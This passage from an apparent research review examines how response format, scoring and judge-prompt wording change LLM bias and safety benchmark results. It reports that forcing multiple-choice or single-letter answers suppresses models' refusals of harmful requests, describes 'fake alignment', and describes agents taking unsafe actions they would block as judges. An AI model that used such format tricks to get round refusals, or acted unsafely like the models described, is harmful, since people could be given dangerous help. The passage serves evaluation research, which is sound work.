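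The instructions given to models can also create disagreement between benchmarks. For the difference-awareness benchmark, the paper lists a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the question) that tells the model to answer as though it knew nothing about protected characteristics such as race or sex. The benchmark rewards nearly the opposite, so a model could lose marks for following the prompt. If so, part of this benchmark's disagreement with other bias tests comes from the prompt.

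Scoring rules can have a similar effect. WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for building weapons, is labelled "unsafe behaviour". Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions, and the team counted each refusal as a wrong answer. Under that rule, a model that knows the answer but refuses to give it gets the same score as a model that doesn't know.

Finally, some of the disagreement may be noise. If two tests measure the same thing but each has a reliability of 0.5, their scores will correlate at only about 0.5. Bias benchmarks are especially prone to noise because many of them score the difference between two rates, which contains the errors of both. The comparison with HELM does little to rule this out, because only one of the 14 benchmarks it covered, a test of detecting toxic comments called Civil Comments, has a safety label.

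## Social bias measured by choices, rating scales, free answers and stories

The bias benchmarks that Desai and colleagues compared differ in their questions, definitions of bias and scoring, so their weak agreement doesn't show how much the response format contributes. Researchers can get a better estimate by keeping the same questions and changing the response format. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) does this with 360 gender questions from BBQ. Only half of the questions give enough context to identify the right person.

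### The same questions in three formats

The team tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, three fairly small open models. In the multiple-choice version, each model received BBQ's usual three options in all six orders. For the rating-scale version, the team turned each question into two statements, one about each person, and the model rated its agreement with each statement on scales of 2 to 10 points. For example, "Who is the scientist?" became "David is the scientist" and "Sandra is the scientist". In the free-answer version, the model received only the context and the question, and a fourth model, Qwen2.5 32B, matched each reply to one of the three original options. Every model answered every version ten times.

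For questions with too little context, the team used the BBQ bias score given earlier, which multiplies the error rate (the share of answers that name a person) by 2r − 1, where r is the share of those answers that follow the stereotype. A model that always answers "unknown" to these questions scores 0, regardless of any bias it has. For questions with enough context, the score is just 2r − 1, which measures the direction of the bias. The team converted each rating on the rating scales to a number between −1 and 1 and counted the middle of the scale as "unknown".

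The table gives the bias scores for questions with too little context, multiplied by 100, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Multiple choice | Rating scale | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.4 (63.5%) | 2.8 (21.8%) | 1.4 (97.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 (50.1%) | 2.5 (42.5%) | 7.9 (80.8%) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.8 (79.0%) | −0.1 (39.4%) | 9.2 (66.3%) |
| Average | 14.3 | 1.7 | 6.2 |

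Multiple choice produces more than twice as much measured bias as free answers. The order of the three models also reverses, with Mistral the most biased in multiple choice and the least biased in free answers. But three models have only six possible orders, so a complete reversal would happen by chance one time in six, and Mistral scored only 0.7 points above Llama in multiple choice. The rating scale gives the same order as multiple choice, although all three models are within three points of one another.

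Response format affected bias scores even when the context contained the answer. On these questions, Mistral scored 8.3 and Llama 6.6 in multiple choice, while no model's free-answer score differed significantly from zero. Gemma showed no bias in multiple choice (−0.3) but scored a significant 5.0 on the rating scale.

Some of the variation within multiple choice must be error, because reordering the options doesn't change how sexist a model is. On questions that use labels such as "man" and "woman", Mistral's bias score was 7.4 when the options were ordered "unknown", male, female, and 30.7 when they were ordered male, "unknown", female. This difference of 23 points is larger than the 16.5 points by which Mistral's score on the same questions fell from multiple choice to free answers. Merzlyakova and colleagues averaged over all six orders, which protects their comparison of formats from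 this error, but an evaluation that uses a single order is still exposed to it.

### Abstention in free answers

A model can get a low bias score because it rarely names anyone or because its choices are balanced when it does. Dividing each score in the table by the share of answers that name a person gives how far those answers lean toward or against the stereotype, which can then be used to calculate the share that follow it.

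| Model | Names a person, multiple choice | Names a person, free answer | Stereotyped when naming, multiple choice | Stereotyped when naming, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.5% | 2.5% | 72% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.9% | 19.2% | 66% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.0% | 33.7% | 76% | 64% |

Mistral's score fell in free text entirely because it made far fewer choices. The choices it did make were no less stereotyped, though the 78 percent comes from only about 90 answers, so it isn't good evidence that they became more stereotyped. Llama shows the same pattern less strongly. Gemma named a person more often in free text but followed the stereotype less often when it did.

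Declining to choose is the right answer when there is too little context, so part of Mistral's improvement is real. But Mistral also declined when the text gave the answer. In one passage, a girl asks to move up to advanced maths, while a boy is scared of failing because maths is too hard. Asked who is bad at maths, Mistral replied that the information did not directly indicate that the boy was. Qwen matched 4,502 of Mistral's 7,200 free answers to "unknown". About 3,510 of these were answers to questions with too little context. The remaining 990 or so make up more than a quarter of Mistral's answers to questions whose context gave the answer. That share is about 18 percent for Llama and 8 percent for Gemma.

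Mistral's low score therefore partly reflects a general tendency to avoid definite answers. It may also reflect errors by the scorer, Qwen, which labeled refusals and off-topic replies "unknown" and sometimes gave real answers that label by mistake. So Merzlyakova and colleagues do not treat lower measured bias in free answers as proof of less underlying bias.

Small changes in the instructions also affect abstention. Gemma's accuracy on questions with too little context rose from 54.9 to 77.7 percent when it was told to explain its reasoning. Two free-answer tests could give different results for the same model because only one includes that instruction. Publishing the abstention rate and the direction of bias separately would at least let readers see where such a difference comes from.

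### Cancellation on rating scales

Abstention can't explain the low scores on the rating scales, because all three models used the middle of the scale less often than they chose "unknown" in multiple choice. Gemma's net score was −0.1, but 24.4 percent of its ratings fell in the most stereotyped fifth of the range, as did 22.3 percent of Llama's and 34.7 percent of Mistral's. Equally strong ratings in the other direction offset nearly all of these in the average. Merzlyakova and colleagues conclude that rating scales can mask stereotyping, and they recommend reporting the share of extreme ratings alongside the average.

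Some of these extreme ratings may come from a model rejecting statements that the text doesn't support, a possibility that Merzlyakova and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the text doesn't say whether David or Sandra is the scientist, and the model strongly disagrees with both statements. If the stereotype is that scientists are men, disagreeing about David counts as −1 and disagreeing about Sandra counts as +1. The average is zero, but half of the ratings look extremely stereotyped even though the model has treated the two people identically.

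A model that agrees with everything would produce the same result. This is a serious possibility because response bias explained most of the differences between models on the personality questionnaire discussed earlier. Researchers could check by comparing the two ratings within each question. A model has a preference if it gives David 5 and Sandra 1, but not if it gives both the same rating.

### Stories that continue a BBQ scenario

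*Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) moves further from multiple choice by asking models to write fiction. One BBQ scenario begins with a man and a woman who both drop out of graduate school. In the original, the man mentions plans to marry and adopt children, and the woman mentions an opportunity to work for an uncle. The benchmark refers to the two speakers only as "one" and "the other" when it gives these details, then asks the model to continue the story. GPT-4 reads the whole text and answers the BBQ question about who decided to pursue a different career, and its answer determines whether the story is labeled biased, counter-biased or undetermined.

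A single story shows little, because somebody has to be the one who marries. The team therefore had each model write two versions with the two people introduced in opposite orders, and scored the pair:

neutrality = (pairs with both stories undetermined + pairs with one biased and one counter-biased story) ÷ all pairs

bias = (biased pairs − counter-biased pairs) ÷ all pairs

A pair with one biased and one counter-biased story counts as neutral because the model went by order of introduction, not gender. If one story is biased or counter-biased and the other is undetermined, the pair counts as half a pair of that kind. For example, out of 100 pairs by Llama 3.3 70B, about 62 were neutral, 25 counted as biased and 7 as counter-biased, which gives a bias score of 0.18.

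Models can produce neutral pairs in quite different ways. Llama followed the order of introduction in 55 of its 62 neutral pairs and left both stories open in the other 7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet left both stories open in 32 of 100 pairs and followed the order of introduction in 22.

The ten models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and the Korean company Naver. All ten wrote more biased stories than counter-biased ones, with scores from 0.10 to 0.18 in English and from 0.13 to 0.25 on a Korean version of the test. The models also answered the ordinary multiple-choice questions with too little context. Across the ten models' average scores, multiple-choice bias and story bias correlate at 0.02 in English and −0.69 in Korean. The team's own regressions give similar results, with a slope of 0.015 in English (p = 0.83) and −0.102 in Korean (p = 0.048).

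These correlations are imprecise because they come from only ten models. Models from the same company aren't independent, but even if all ten were, the 95 percent interval for English would run from about −0.62 to 0.64, so the two formats could still be moderately related. The Korean interval, about −0.92 to −0.11, excludes a positive relation.

Comparing older and newer models helps explain the negative figure. Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, multiple-choice bias in Korean fell from 0.29 to 0.11, while story bias rose from 0.13 to 0.25. Jin and colleagues observe that stronger models within a family tend to show less bias in multiple choice and more in stories, although Anthropic's two models did not follow this pattern in English. A plausible reason is that stronger models are better at recognising when the text doesn't contain the answer, which helps in multiple choice but is of little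 use when a model has to invent what happens next.

### Bias in compressed models

Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, tested whether bias scores from different formats change in the same way when a model is quantized, meaning that its parameters are stored with fewer bits so that it can run on cheaper hardware. Ferrara tested Qwen3.6-27B at 16 bits per parameter and in versions compressed to as little as 1.1 bits. The free-answer test consisted of 320 requests in eight languages, and the model could introduce a stereotype unprompted in its answers.

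| Measure | 16 bits | 5.2 bits | 2.8 bits | 1.1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| BBQ accuracy, too little context | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Free answers with a stereotype, judged by Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Free answers with a stereotype, judged by Qwen3 8B | – | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |

Refusal and multiple-choice bias barely changed, but Claude Sonnet 5 found a stereotype in about one in four free answers. A buyer who checked only the first two rows would have missed this.

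Ferrara does not establish whether compression makes the problem worse. The rate nearly doubles under the Qwen judge but is roughly flat under the Claude judge. On a second free-text benchmark, the rate rose between 5.2 and 2.8 bits under both judges, from 13.5 to 23.0 percent under Claude. But when Ferrara screened five other model families with smaller samples, no family's change was larger than the uncertainty. The free-answer rows also have no figure for the uncompressed model, so the one-in-four rate may have existed before any compression. The paper's abstract nevertheless calls increased bias the "principal side effect" of quantization, which is more than these results support.

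The contrast between 97 percent accuracy and a 24 percent stereotype rate doesn't measure the effect of format either, because the two tests use different questions. Some of the free-answer requests were loaded, and a model could comply with one without asserting a stereotype. Ferrara had 48 of the 1.1-bit model's flagged answers graded again by a judge independent of the Qwen judge that had flagged them, which found no biased content in 10. Ferrara also suggests that the training data may have included BBQ questions, in which case the model could have learned to handle that format in particular.

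A multiple-choice average can also stay flat because changes in individual answers cancel out. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 compressed versions of them. On BBQ questions with too little context, compression changed the selected option 13 to 14 percent of the time even where the overall score did not change significantly. Across the paper's benchmarks, bias rose by up to 18.6 percent for some social groups and fell by up to 14.1 percent for others. Fewer answers can have changed in Ferrara's results, at most about 6 percent, because the error rate was about 3 percent both before and after compression.

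### Is format error or part of what is being measured?

These results have two possible interpretations. The first is that a model has a single tendency to stereotype, which each format measures with its own distortions. If so, researchers should correct the distortions they can and average over formats to remove the rest. The second is that choosing between people, rating them and writing about them are different behaviours, so an average over formats would not describe anything a model does. Merzlyakova and colleagues favour the second interpretation and describe bias as multidimensional.

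The effect of option order supports the first reading for at least part of the variation. So does some consistency across formats in which stereotypes are strongest. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, gave BBQ to eleven models. On questions with too little context to answer, the average bias score was about 25 for age, 15 for disability and 5 for gender. In the English stories that Jin and colleagues collected, age also ranked first, disability third and gender fifth of nine categories. The two studies used different models, but rankings of stereotypes seem to be more consistent across formats than rankings of models. That would make sense if the models had learned similar stereotypes from similar text and differed mainly in how they handle each format.

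*Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (Liang and Mahmoud, 2025) found that age had the lowest bias on BBQ but the highest on a test in which models associate words with social groups.

The negative correlation in Korean is hard to reconcile with the first reading. In the additive model described earlier, two unrelated methods for measuring one trait correlate at λ², which can't be negative. A negative correlation requires something that lowers one score and raises the other, as general ability may do here. Excluding abstentions doesn't make the results fit a single trait either. When the models named a person, Gemma's answers were the most stereotyped of the three in multiple choice and the least stereotyped in free text.

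The direction of bias can reverse between formats. Weeber and colleagues asked models and about 500 people to read descriptions of flat-hunters and rate, on a five-point scale, how likely they would be to invite each one to a viewing. People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men who are not trans. The chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B rated trans women 0.15 and 0.08 points higher, yet both models gave stereotyped answers to BBQ's questions on gender identity. The attributes don't match exactly across the tests, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of identical items.

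Weeber and colleagues suspect that words such as "trans" trigger polite behaviour that the models learned in training. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) similarly reports little stereotyping when models face direct questions and much more in indirect tasks. The number of people being judged may also matter. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports that models were almost free of bias when they judged groups one at a time but showed strong stereotyped preferences when they had to compare them. A rating scale usually presents one person and multiple choice presents two, so this difference could explain some of the gap between the two formats' results. Software that scores job applicants one by one may therefore be safer than software that picks the better of two.

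One way to decide between the two readings is to test how well scores predict bias in realistic use. If differences between formats are measurement error, a good estimate of the single trait should predict bias in every kind of use. If the formats measure separate behaviours, each format should mainly predict bias in uses that resemble it.

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, tried a version of this test with gender and occupations. They gave seven models short artificial tasks, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to, and then had them write bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users and exercises for people learning English. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three measures in the artificial tasks. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected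 on average from picking a model at random. The realistic tasks also disagreed with one another, which fits the second reading and suggests that "writing" may be too broad a category. However, these are old models, and the artificial tasks did not include BBQ.

*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models with more lifelike requests. Its benchmark has about 400 questions in versions that differ only in the user's sex, race or religion. For example, when a company founder asked for an email proposing a fair split of shares, Grok 4 suggested 40 percent for a male founder and an equal 33 percent for a female one. An LLM judge compares the replies and discounts those that openly discuss a bias instead of acting on it. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed the least bias of the nine models tested.

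Replacing labels such as "female" with typical first names reduced the scores by about 40 percent. The team had selected questions because their labelled versions produced bias, so some decline was likely with any rewording. The drop therefore may not contradict the idea that explicit labels make models behave better.

A stronger test would give the same nine models BBQ questions in both multiple-choice and free-answer form and see which scores better predict their behaviour on these requests. Free-answer scores would have an advantage simply because the requests also call for free text, which an LLM judge scores. The test would also need a realistic task that ends in a choice, such as selecting one of two job applicants. If multiple-choice scores better predicted the selections and free-answer scores better predicted the written replies, it would be hard to defend treating format as mere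 error.

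## Harmful requests posed as multiple-choice questions

A model can refuse a harmful free-text request in its own words. When the same request is posed as a multiple-choice question, the model can refuse only by picking a refusal from the list or by disobeying the instruction to choose. Changing the format can therefore remove the safe answer as well as add measurement error.

### Safe replies, unsafe choices

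For *Fake Alignment*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023) wrote questions about fairness, harm to individuals, legality, privacy and civic virtue. One example was how to pass a drug test while still using drugs. The reported percentages imply 15 questions per topic, or 75 in all. In one version, the model wrote its own answer and GPT-4 judged whether it was safe. In the other, the model saw two answers, one safe and one harmful, and had to choose the better one.

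The 14 models, all from 2023 or earlier, gave safe answers to 95 percent of the questions in free text but only 51 percent in multiple choice. The change of format also altered the ranking. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 100 percent in free text and 96 percent in multiple choice, while Baichuan2-13B fell from 100 to 45 percent, and from a tie for first place to a tie for ninth.

Wang and colleagues call this "fake alignment". In their view, safety training taught the models a style of answering dangerous questions without teaching them what makes an answer safe. A model could then produce a standard refusal but fail to recognise one in a list.

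"Fake Alignment: Are LLMs Really Aligned Well?" proposes two measures. The consistency score is the share of questions on which the multiple-choice and free-text formats give the same verdict. A model that fails every question in both formats would get a perfect score. The consistent safety score avoids this by counting only questions that a model passes in both formats, so it can't exceed the model's score in either one. Baichuan2-13B passed every free-text question, so its consistent safety score must equal its multiple-choice score of 45 percent. This is a better estimate of the model's safety than its free-text score only if its multiple-choice failures reflect a lack of safety.

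### Were the models just bad at multiple choice?

To rule out this explanation, Wang and colleagues gave the models 100 science questions in both formats. The average multiple-choice score was only about 5 points lower than the free-text score. ChatGLM2-6B passed only 17 percent of the safety questions but answered 71 percent of the science questions correctly in multiple choice, so it could handle the format.

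However, an average can't show whether the models that failed the safety questions were also the weakest at multiple choice. The published scores cover two traits and two methods, which is enough for a small multitrait-multimethod matrix.

| Scores compared across the 14 models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Safety in multiple choice and in free text | 0.46 |
| Science in multiple choice and in free text | 0.57 |
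| Safety and science, both in multiple choice | 0.92 |
| Safety and science, both in free text | 0.36 |
| Safety in multiple choice, science in free text | 0.64 |
| Safety in free text, science in multiple choice | 0.29 |

The multiple-choice safety test does badly by Campbell and Fiske's criteria. It ranks models almost exactly as a science test in the same format does (a correlation of 0.92), and even free-text science predicts it better than free-text safety does. Some of this is a ceiling effect, because all the free-text safety scores lie between 85 and 100 percent, which limits how strongly they can correlate with anything. Gringras found a similar narrowing on BBQ, where models differed by 6.7 points in multiple choice and 2.5 in free text. But a ceiling in free text can't explain the correlation between the two multiple-choice tests. General ability and skill at the format probably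 both contribute to it.

The scoring may have exaggerated the failures. A model passed a safety question only if it chose the safe answer in every order of the options, and the paper mentions no such rule for the science questions. With two options, a model that guesses at random would pass 25 percent of the questions, and one that always picks the first option would pass none. The model MOSS passed 11 percent. It may have preferred the harmful answers or picked the same letter nearly every time, regardless of the answers' content.

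The strict rule explains only part of ChatGLM2-6B's lower score on the safety questions. The model would score its 71 percent on the science questions if it knew 61 percent of the answers and guessed the rest from four options. If it had recognised safe answers equally often, it would have passed at least 61 percent of the safety questions, even under the strict rule. It seems to have been worse at recognising safe answers than correct scientific ones, though comparing two long replies may also be harder than picking a short fact.

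The wording of the question also affected scores. Under the standard prompt, models chose the "better" answer, which they might take to mean the more helpful one. Under another prompt, they first judged whether each answer was safe and then chose the safer one. Vicuna-7B rose from 25 to 51 percent and Baichuan2-7B from 20 to 47, while GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 96 to 84. Wang and colleagues credit step-by-step reasoning for the gains, but the new prompt also made safety the explicit criterion.

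The researchers also tested their explanation by fine-tuning two models (training them further) on safe answers to the test's own free-text questions. Both then scored 100 percent in free text. In multiple choice, ChatGLM2-6B gained 12 points and MOSS lost 4. This shows that a model can learn safe replies without learning to choose them, but memorising 75 answers does not closely resemble full safety training. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions from a separate dataset worked much better, raising ChatGLM2-6B's consistent safety score by 69 points. The model may have learned better judgement, or only how to answer safety questions in this format.

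### When every option is harmful

In that test, the list always included a safe answer. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) left it out in *When Choices Become Risks*. They wrote 300 harmful how-to questions in Chinese, translated them into English, and gave each one four harmful answers to choose from, with no option to refuse. They tested 14 models with seven versions of each question, ranging from the bare request to versions that asked the model to choose an option and justify it. GPT-4o judged every answer under three differently worded prompts, and the researchers settled disagreements.

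On average, 6 percent of answers to the bare English requests were labelled harmful. This rose to 56 percent when the model had to choose an option and explain why. For the Chinese requests, the averages were 5 and 56 percent.

Endorsing a harmful option is less serious than writing instructions for a crime, so a broad definition of harm could have inflated the increase. Chen and colleagues therefore also did a stricter count, which included only answers with concrete steps or other substantial practical help. The English average still rose from 5 to 52 percent in this count.

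Adding a refusal as a fifth option to the same questions greatly changed the results for most of the six models retested. The table gives harmful-response rates in English.

| Model | Free text | Forced choice | Forced choice plus refusal option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.7% | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.3% | 96.7% | 6.7% |
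| Qwen3-Max | 1.7% | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.3% | 70.0% | 64.7% |

A system prompt about safety also brought GPT-4o down to 1.3 percent. It was the only model on which the team tried this.

Llama is the exception. It chose the refusal option only 2 percent of the time but refused in its own words 33 percent of the time, so the lack of a refusal option can't have been the main cause of its harmful answers.

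Forced choice raised models' rates by very different amounts, from less than 4 points for GPT-5 to 95 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek looks safer than Gemini 2.5 Pro in free text (1.3 against 7.7 percent) but much less safe under forced choice (96.7 against 21.3 percent).

Across all the models, counting Qwen3-8B with and without reasoning as two models, the rank correlation between free text and forced choice is only 0.33 in each language. Within each format, the ranking is fairly stable across languages. The English and Chinese rankings correlate at 0.84 in free text and 0.94 under forced choice. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the formats, even though many free-text rates are close to zero.

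Stronger models were unsafe on some sets of questions. Under forced choice, Claude Sonnet 4 gave harmful answers to Chinese questions written by GPT-5 99.7 percent of the time, and GPT-5 itself did so 82.7 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues caution that these questions may be more ambiguous than the human-written ones, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

### Surveys without a "don't know" option

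Survey researchers face a similar problem when they leave out "don't know" as an answer option. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, asked 4,810 Americans about eight political issues and gave a random half of them a "don't know" option. Everyone could skip questions, but people without the option did so only 10 times in 19,240 answers. Those with the option skipped or said "don't know" 2,868 times. DeepSeek V3.2 behaved similarly, giving harmful answers to nearly all the forced-choice questions until it could select a refusal.

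Leaving out a "don't know" option can shift the level of responses or change how groups rank. Pew Research Center's *How adding a ‘Don’t know’ response option can affect cross-national survey results* (2023) reports that when Americans could say they had never heard of Narendra Modi, the share with "some confidence" in him fell by 14 points and the share with "not too much" by 17. Comparisons between countries mostly stayed the same. In Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment, however, adding the option reversed whether the best-informed or the least-informed group was more supportive on two issues, infrastructure and abortion.

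There is also an argument against offering the option, which is that it may hide real opinions. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, in *The impact of no opinion response options on data quality*, found that a no-opinion option attracted people who put little effort into answering, and that leaving it out did not make the answers worse. Tests of social bias give this argument some support. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* found that models chose a group less often when they had a neutral option, but their remaining choices were still strongly skewed.

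This argument doesn't apply to harmful requests. A neutral answer in a bias test may conceal the preference the evaluator wants to measure, but refusal is the behaviour that a compliance test is meant to measure. If the format has no refusal option, the test mostly measures whether a model will disobey the format to refuse. That is still worth knowing for software that accepts only a fixed set of answers, but it is a poor guide to how the model behaves in ordinary conversation.

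Adding an option can also distort results. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding "Unknown" to true-or-false questions lowered accuracy by about 20 points, because models abstained on questions they had previously answered correctly. Adding it to questions with four lettered options made little difference. An evaluator who adds a refusal option should therefore also test it on harmless questions.

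When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama only on refusals of harmful multiple-choice questions, it began to refuse harmless ones in the same format. After they added harmless examples, the harmful-response rate on 60 new questions fell from 65 to 0 percent, and the model refused none of 60 harmless questions.

### The instruction to answer with a letter

Multiple choice can suppress refusal even when the options are ordinary exam answers. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on the 3,668 questions in WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for building weapons. Llama refused about 10 percent of the questions in free text and Qwen about 1 percent, but both almost never refused in multiple choice. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they had refused in free text as on the others, so the scores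 reflected knowledge and revealed little about willingness to share it.

The team then varied the instructions for 154 questions that Llama usually refused in free text but answered correctly in multiple choice. Nearly all of Llama's refusals begin with "I". When the prompt contained only the question and its options, the probability of that first word was about 50 percent. Adding an instruction to reply with a single letter cut it to about 5 percent.

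The results from Chen and colleagues broadly fit this. Listing harmful options without asking for a choice raised the average harmful-response rate in English only from 6 to about 13 percent. But the options also matter, since removing them while still asking GPT-4o for an answer with an explanation cut its harmful-response rate on the Chinese questions from 31 to 9 percent.

Epifantsev and colleagues suggest that selecting a letter competes with refusal inside the model. To test this, they disabled the ten attention heads (components that pass information between parts of a text) that contributed most to the choice of letter. Llama's probability of starting a refusal rose from under 1 percent to about 5 percent. This supports the idea, but the effect is small compared with that of removing the instruction, and it did not appear in Qwen.

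Larger models may behave differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5's many refusals on WMDP, which Desai and colleagues recorded, happened in multiple choice.

### Judging an action and choosing one

Restricting a model's answers can also make it look safer. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including the recent DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3, on 300 pairs of situations. A single fact, such as whether a policy permits a file upload, makes a proposed action safe in one situation of each pair and unsafe in the other. In one format, the models judged whether to allow or block the action, and in the other they decided for themselves what to do next. They could stop in either format, so the safe response was always available.

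When the models acted as judges, making the proposed action unsafe raised the rate at which they blocked it by 53 to 73 percentage points. When they chose their own next step, making the action unsafe reduced the rate at which they took it by only 2 to 42 points. GLM-4.7-Flash ranked third of the six models as a judge but last when it had to act, taking the proposed action in 98 percent of the unsafe situations.

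Part of the difference came from the prompt's framing. Presenting the decision as a safety checkpoint made all six models 8 to 29 points more sensitive to the dangerous fact. The effect of allowing them only to take the proposed action or stop varied by model, so no single correction could convert scores from one format to the other.

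## Changing the scorer while the answers stay fixed

Most of the comparisons so far changed what the models wrote as well as how evaluators scored it. When researchers instead rescore a saved set of answers, any change in the results must come from the scorer.

### Twelve wordings of one judge prompt

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) used this approach to test the effect of an LLM judge's prompt. Six models each answered HarmBench's 400 text behaviours once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every answer under 12 prompts, which gave 28,812 judgments.

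All 12 prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour in question. Half told the judge to break an answer into claims and assess each one, and the other half asked for a single overall verdict. Half described the judge as a safety expert, and half gave it no persona. Zhang wrote each of the four resulting combinations in three wordings.

| Model | Lowest harmful-response rate | Highest | Swing in points | Largest swing from rewording alone |
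|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Average | – | – | 13.4 | 10.8 |

The last column compares only prompts with the same structure and the same kind of framing, so rewording alone can produce 10.8 points of the 13.4-point average swing. The differences Zhang had planned to study had smaller effects. Prompts that asked for an overall verdict gave an average rate of 13.6 percent, compared with 10.7 percent for claim-by-claim prompts, and leaving out the persona raised the average from 11.4 to 12.9 percent.

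Some of the wordings mean almost the same thing. DeepSeek's rate was 21.1 percent with the instruction "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition" and 35.1 percent with "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level". Zhang suggests that such wordings make the judge more or less strict, but doesn't establish why. The paper prints these opening instructions in full but only summarises the message that followed them, so differences in that message may have contributed.

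### Strictness and the order of the models

Zhang compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. The average tau between prompts was 0.89. Six models form 15 pairs, so the rankings from two prompts typically differed in the order of at most one pair. DeepSeek had the highest rate under every prompt, and MiniMax had the lowest or tied for it.

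Most of the effect is therefore a change in strictness, but a stricter prompt raised some models' rates more than others. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 3.2 percent under one prompt to 5.2 percent under another, while Kimi's rose from 3.9 to 17.7 percent. Kimi may have given more borderline answers, which only a strict judge counts as harmful. Because the increases differ, a buyer couldn't correct for a stricter prompt by raising the pass mark by a fixed number of points.

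The models' ranking was least stable where their rates were similar. Zhang resampled the 400 behaviours 1,000 times and counted how often at least two prompts ranked a pair of models differently. This happened in 84 percent of the samples for GLM-5 and Sonnet, 68 percent for Kimi and Sonnet, and 56 percent for GPT-4.1 and Kimi. A sample counts even if only one of the 12 prompts deviates, so these percentages can make the disagreement look larger than it was. In the actual results, GLM-5 looked less safe than Sonnet under nine prompts, tied with it under one, and looked safer by at most 1.8 points under the other two.

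The stable rankings also depend on using the same prompt for all models. Sonnet's highest rate was 21.9 percent and DeepSeek's lowest was 13.3 percent. Someone comparing two papers that used different prompts could therefore conclude that DeepSeek was safer, although Sonnet had the lower rate under all 12 prompts. Sonnet also judged its own answers, which could have affected its place in the ranking.

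### Copyright and harassment

The choice of prompt mattered far more for some harms than for others. For copyright, the harmful-response rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 prompts. For harassment it did not vary at all, and for the other five categories it varied by 1.6 to 5.4 points. The harassment result is little evidence of how reliable the judge is, because the judge found no harmful answers in that category under any prompt.

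Copyright makes up 100 of the 400 behaviours, so a 39.6-point change there moves the overall rate by 9.9 points. Averaged over the six models, the overall rate ran from 5.7 to 17.6 percent, a range of 11.9 points. Copyright therefore seems to account for about four fifths of that range, though this is an estimate because the paper's category averages don't quite add up to its overall average.

Zhang's explanation is that people can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. The definition of harm also fits this category poorly, because song lyrics or a page of a novel are not actionable information. HarmBench's own procedure avoids the problem by using a program to look for the protected text. Standard HarmBench scores should therefore depend less on the judge prompt's wording than the 24-point swing suggests.

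The smaller swings in other categories can still matter where harmful answers are rare. For illegal activities, the swing was 3.1 points, almost as large as the average rate of 3.4 percent.

### Adding two more judges

In a second experiment, Zhang divided the same 12 prompts among three judges. Sonnet received the first two wordings of the claim-by-claim prompts, MiniMax M2 the first two wordings of the overall-verdict prompts, and GLM-5 the third wording of both types.

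Zhang measured agreement on individual answers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two scorers would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The average kappa between prompts was 0.62 when Sonnet was the only judge and 0.47 with three judges. The average tau fell from 0.89 to 0.74, so with three judges, two prompts typically disagreed about the order of two of the 15 pairs of models.

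Each judge in this experiment scored answers to different prompts, which confounds a direct comparison between judges. GLM-5 labelled 14.2 percent of answers harmful, MiniMax 8.6 percent and Sonnet 7.9 percent. On the same prompts, however, GLM-5 and MiniMax were both more lenient than Sonnet, which in the first experiment had averaged 17.0 percent on the prompts later given to GLM-5 and 11.6 percent on those later given to MiniMax.

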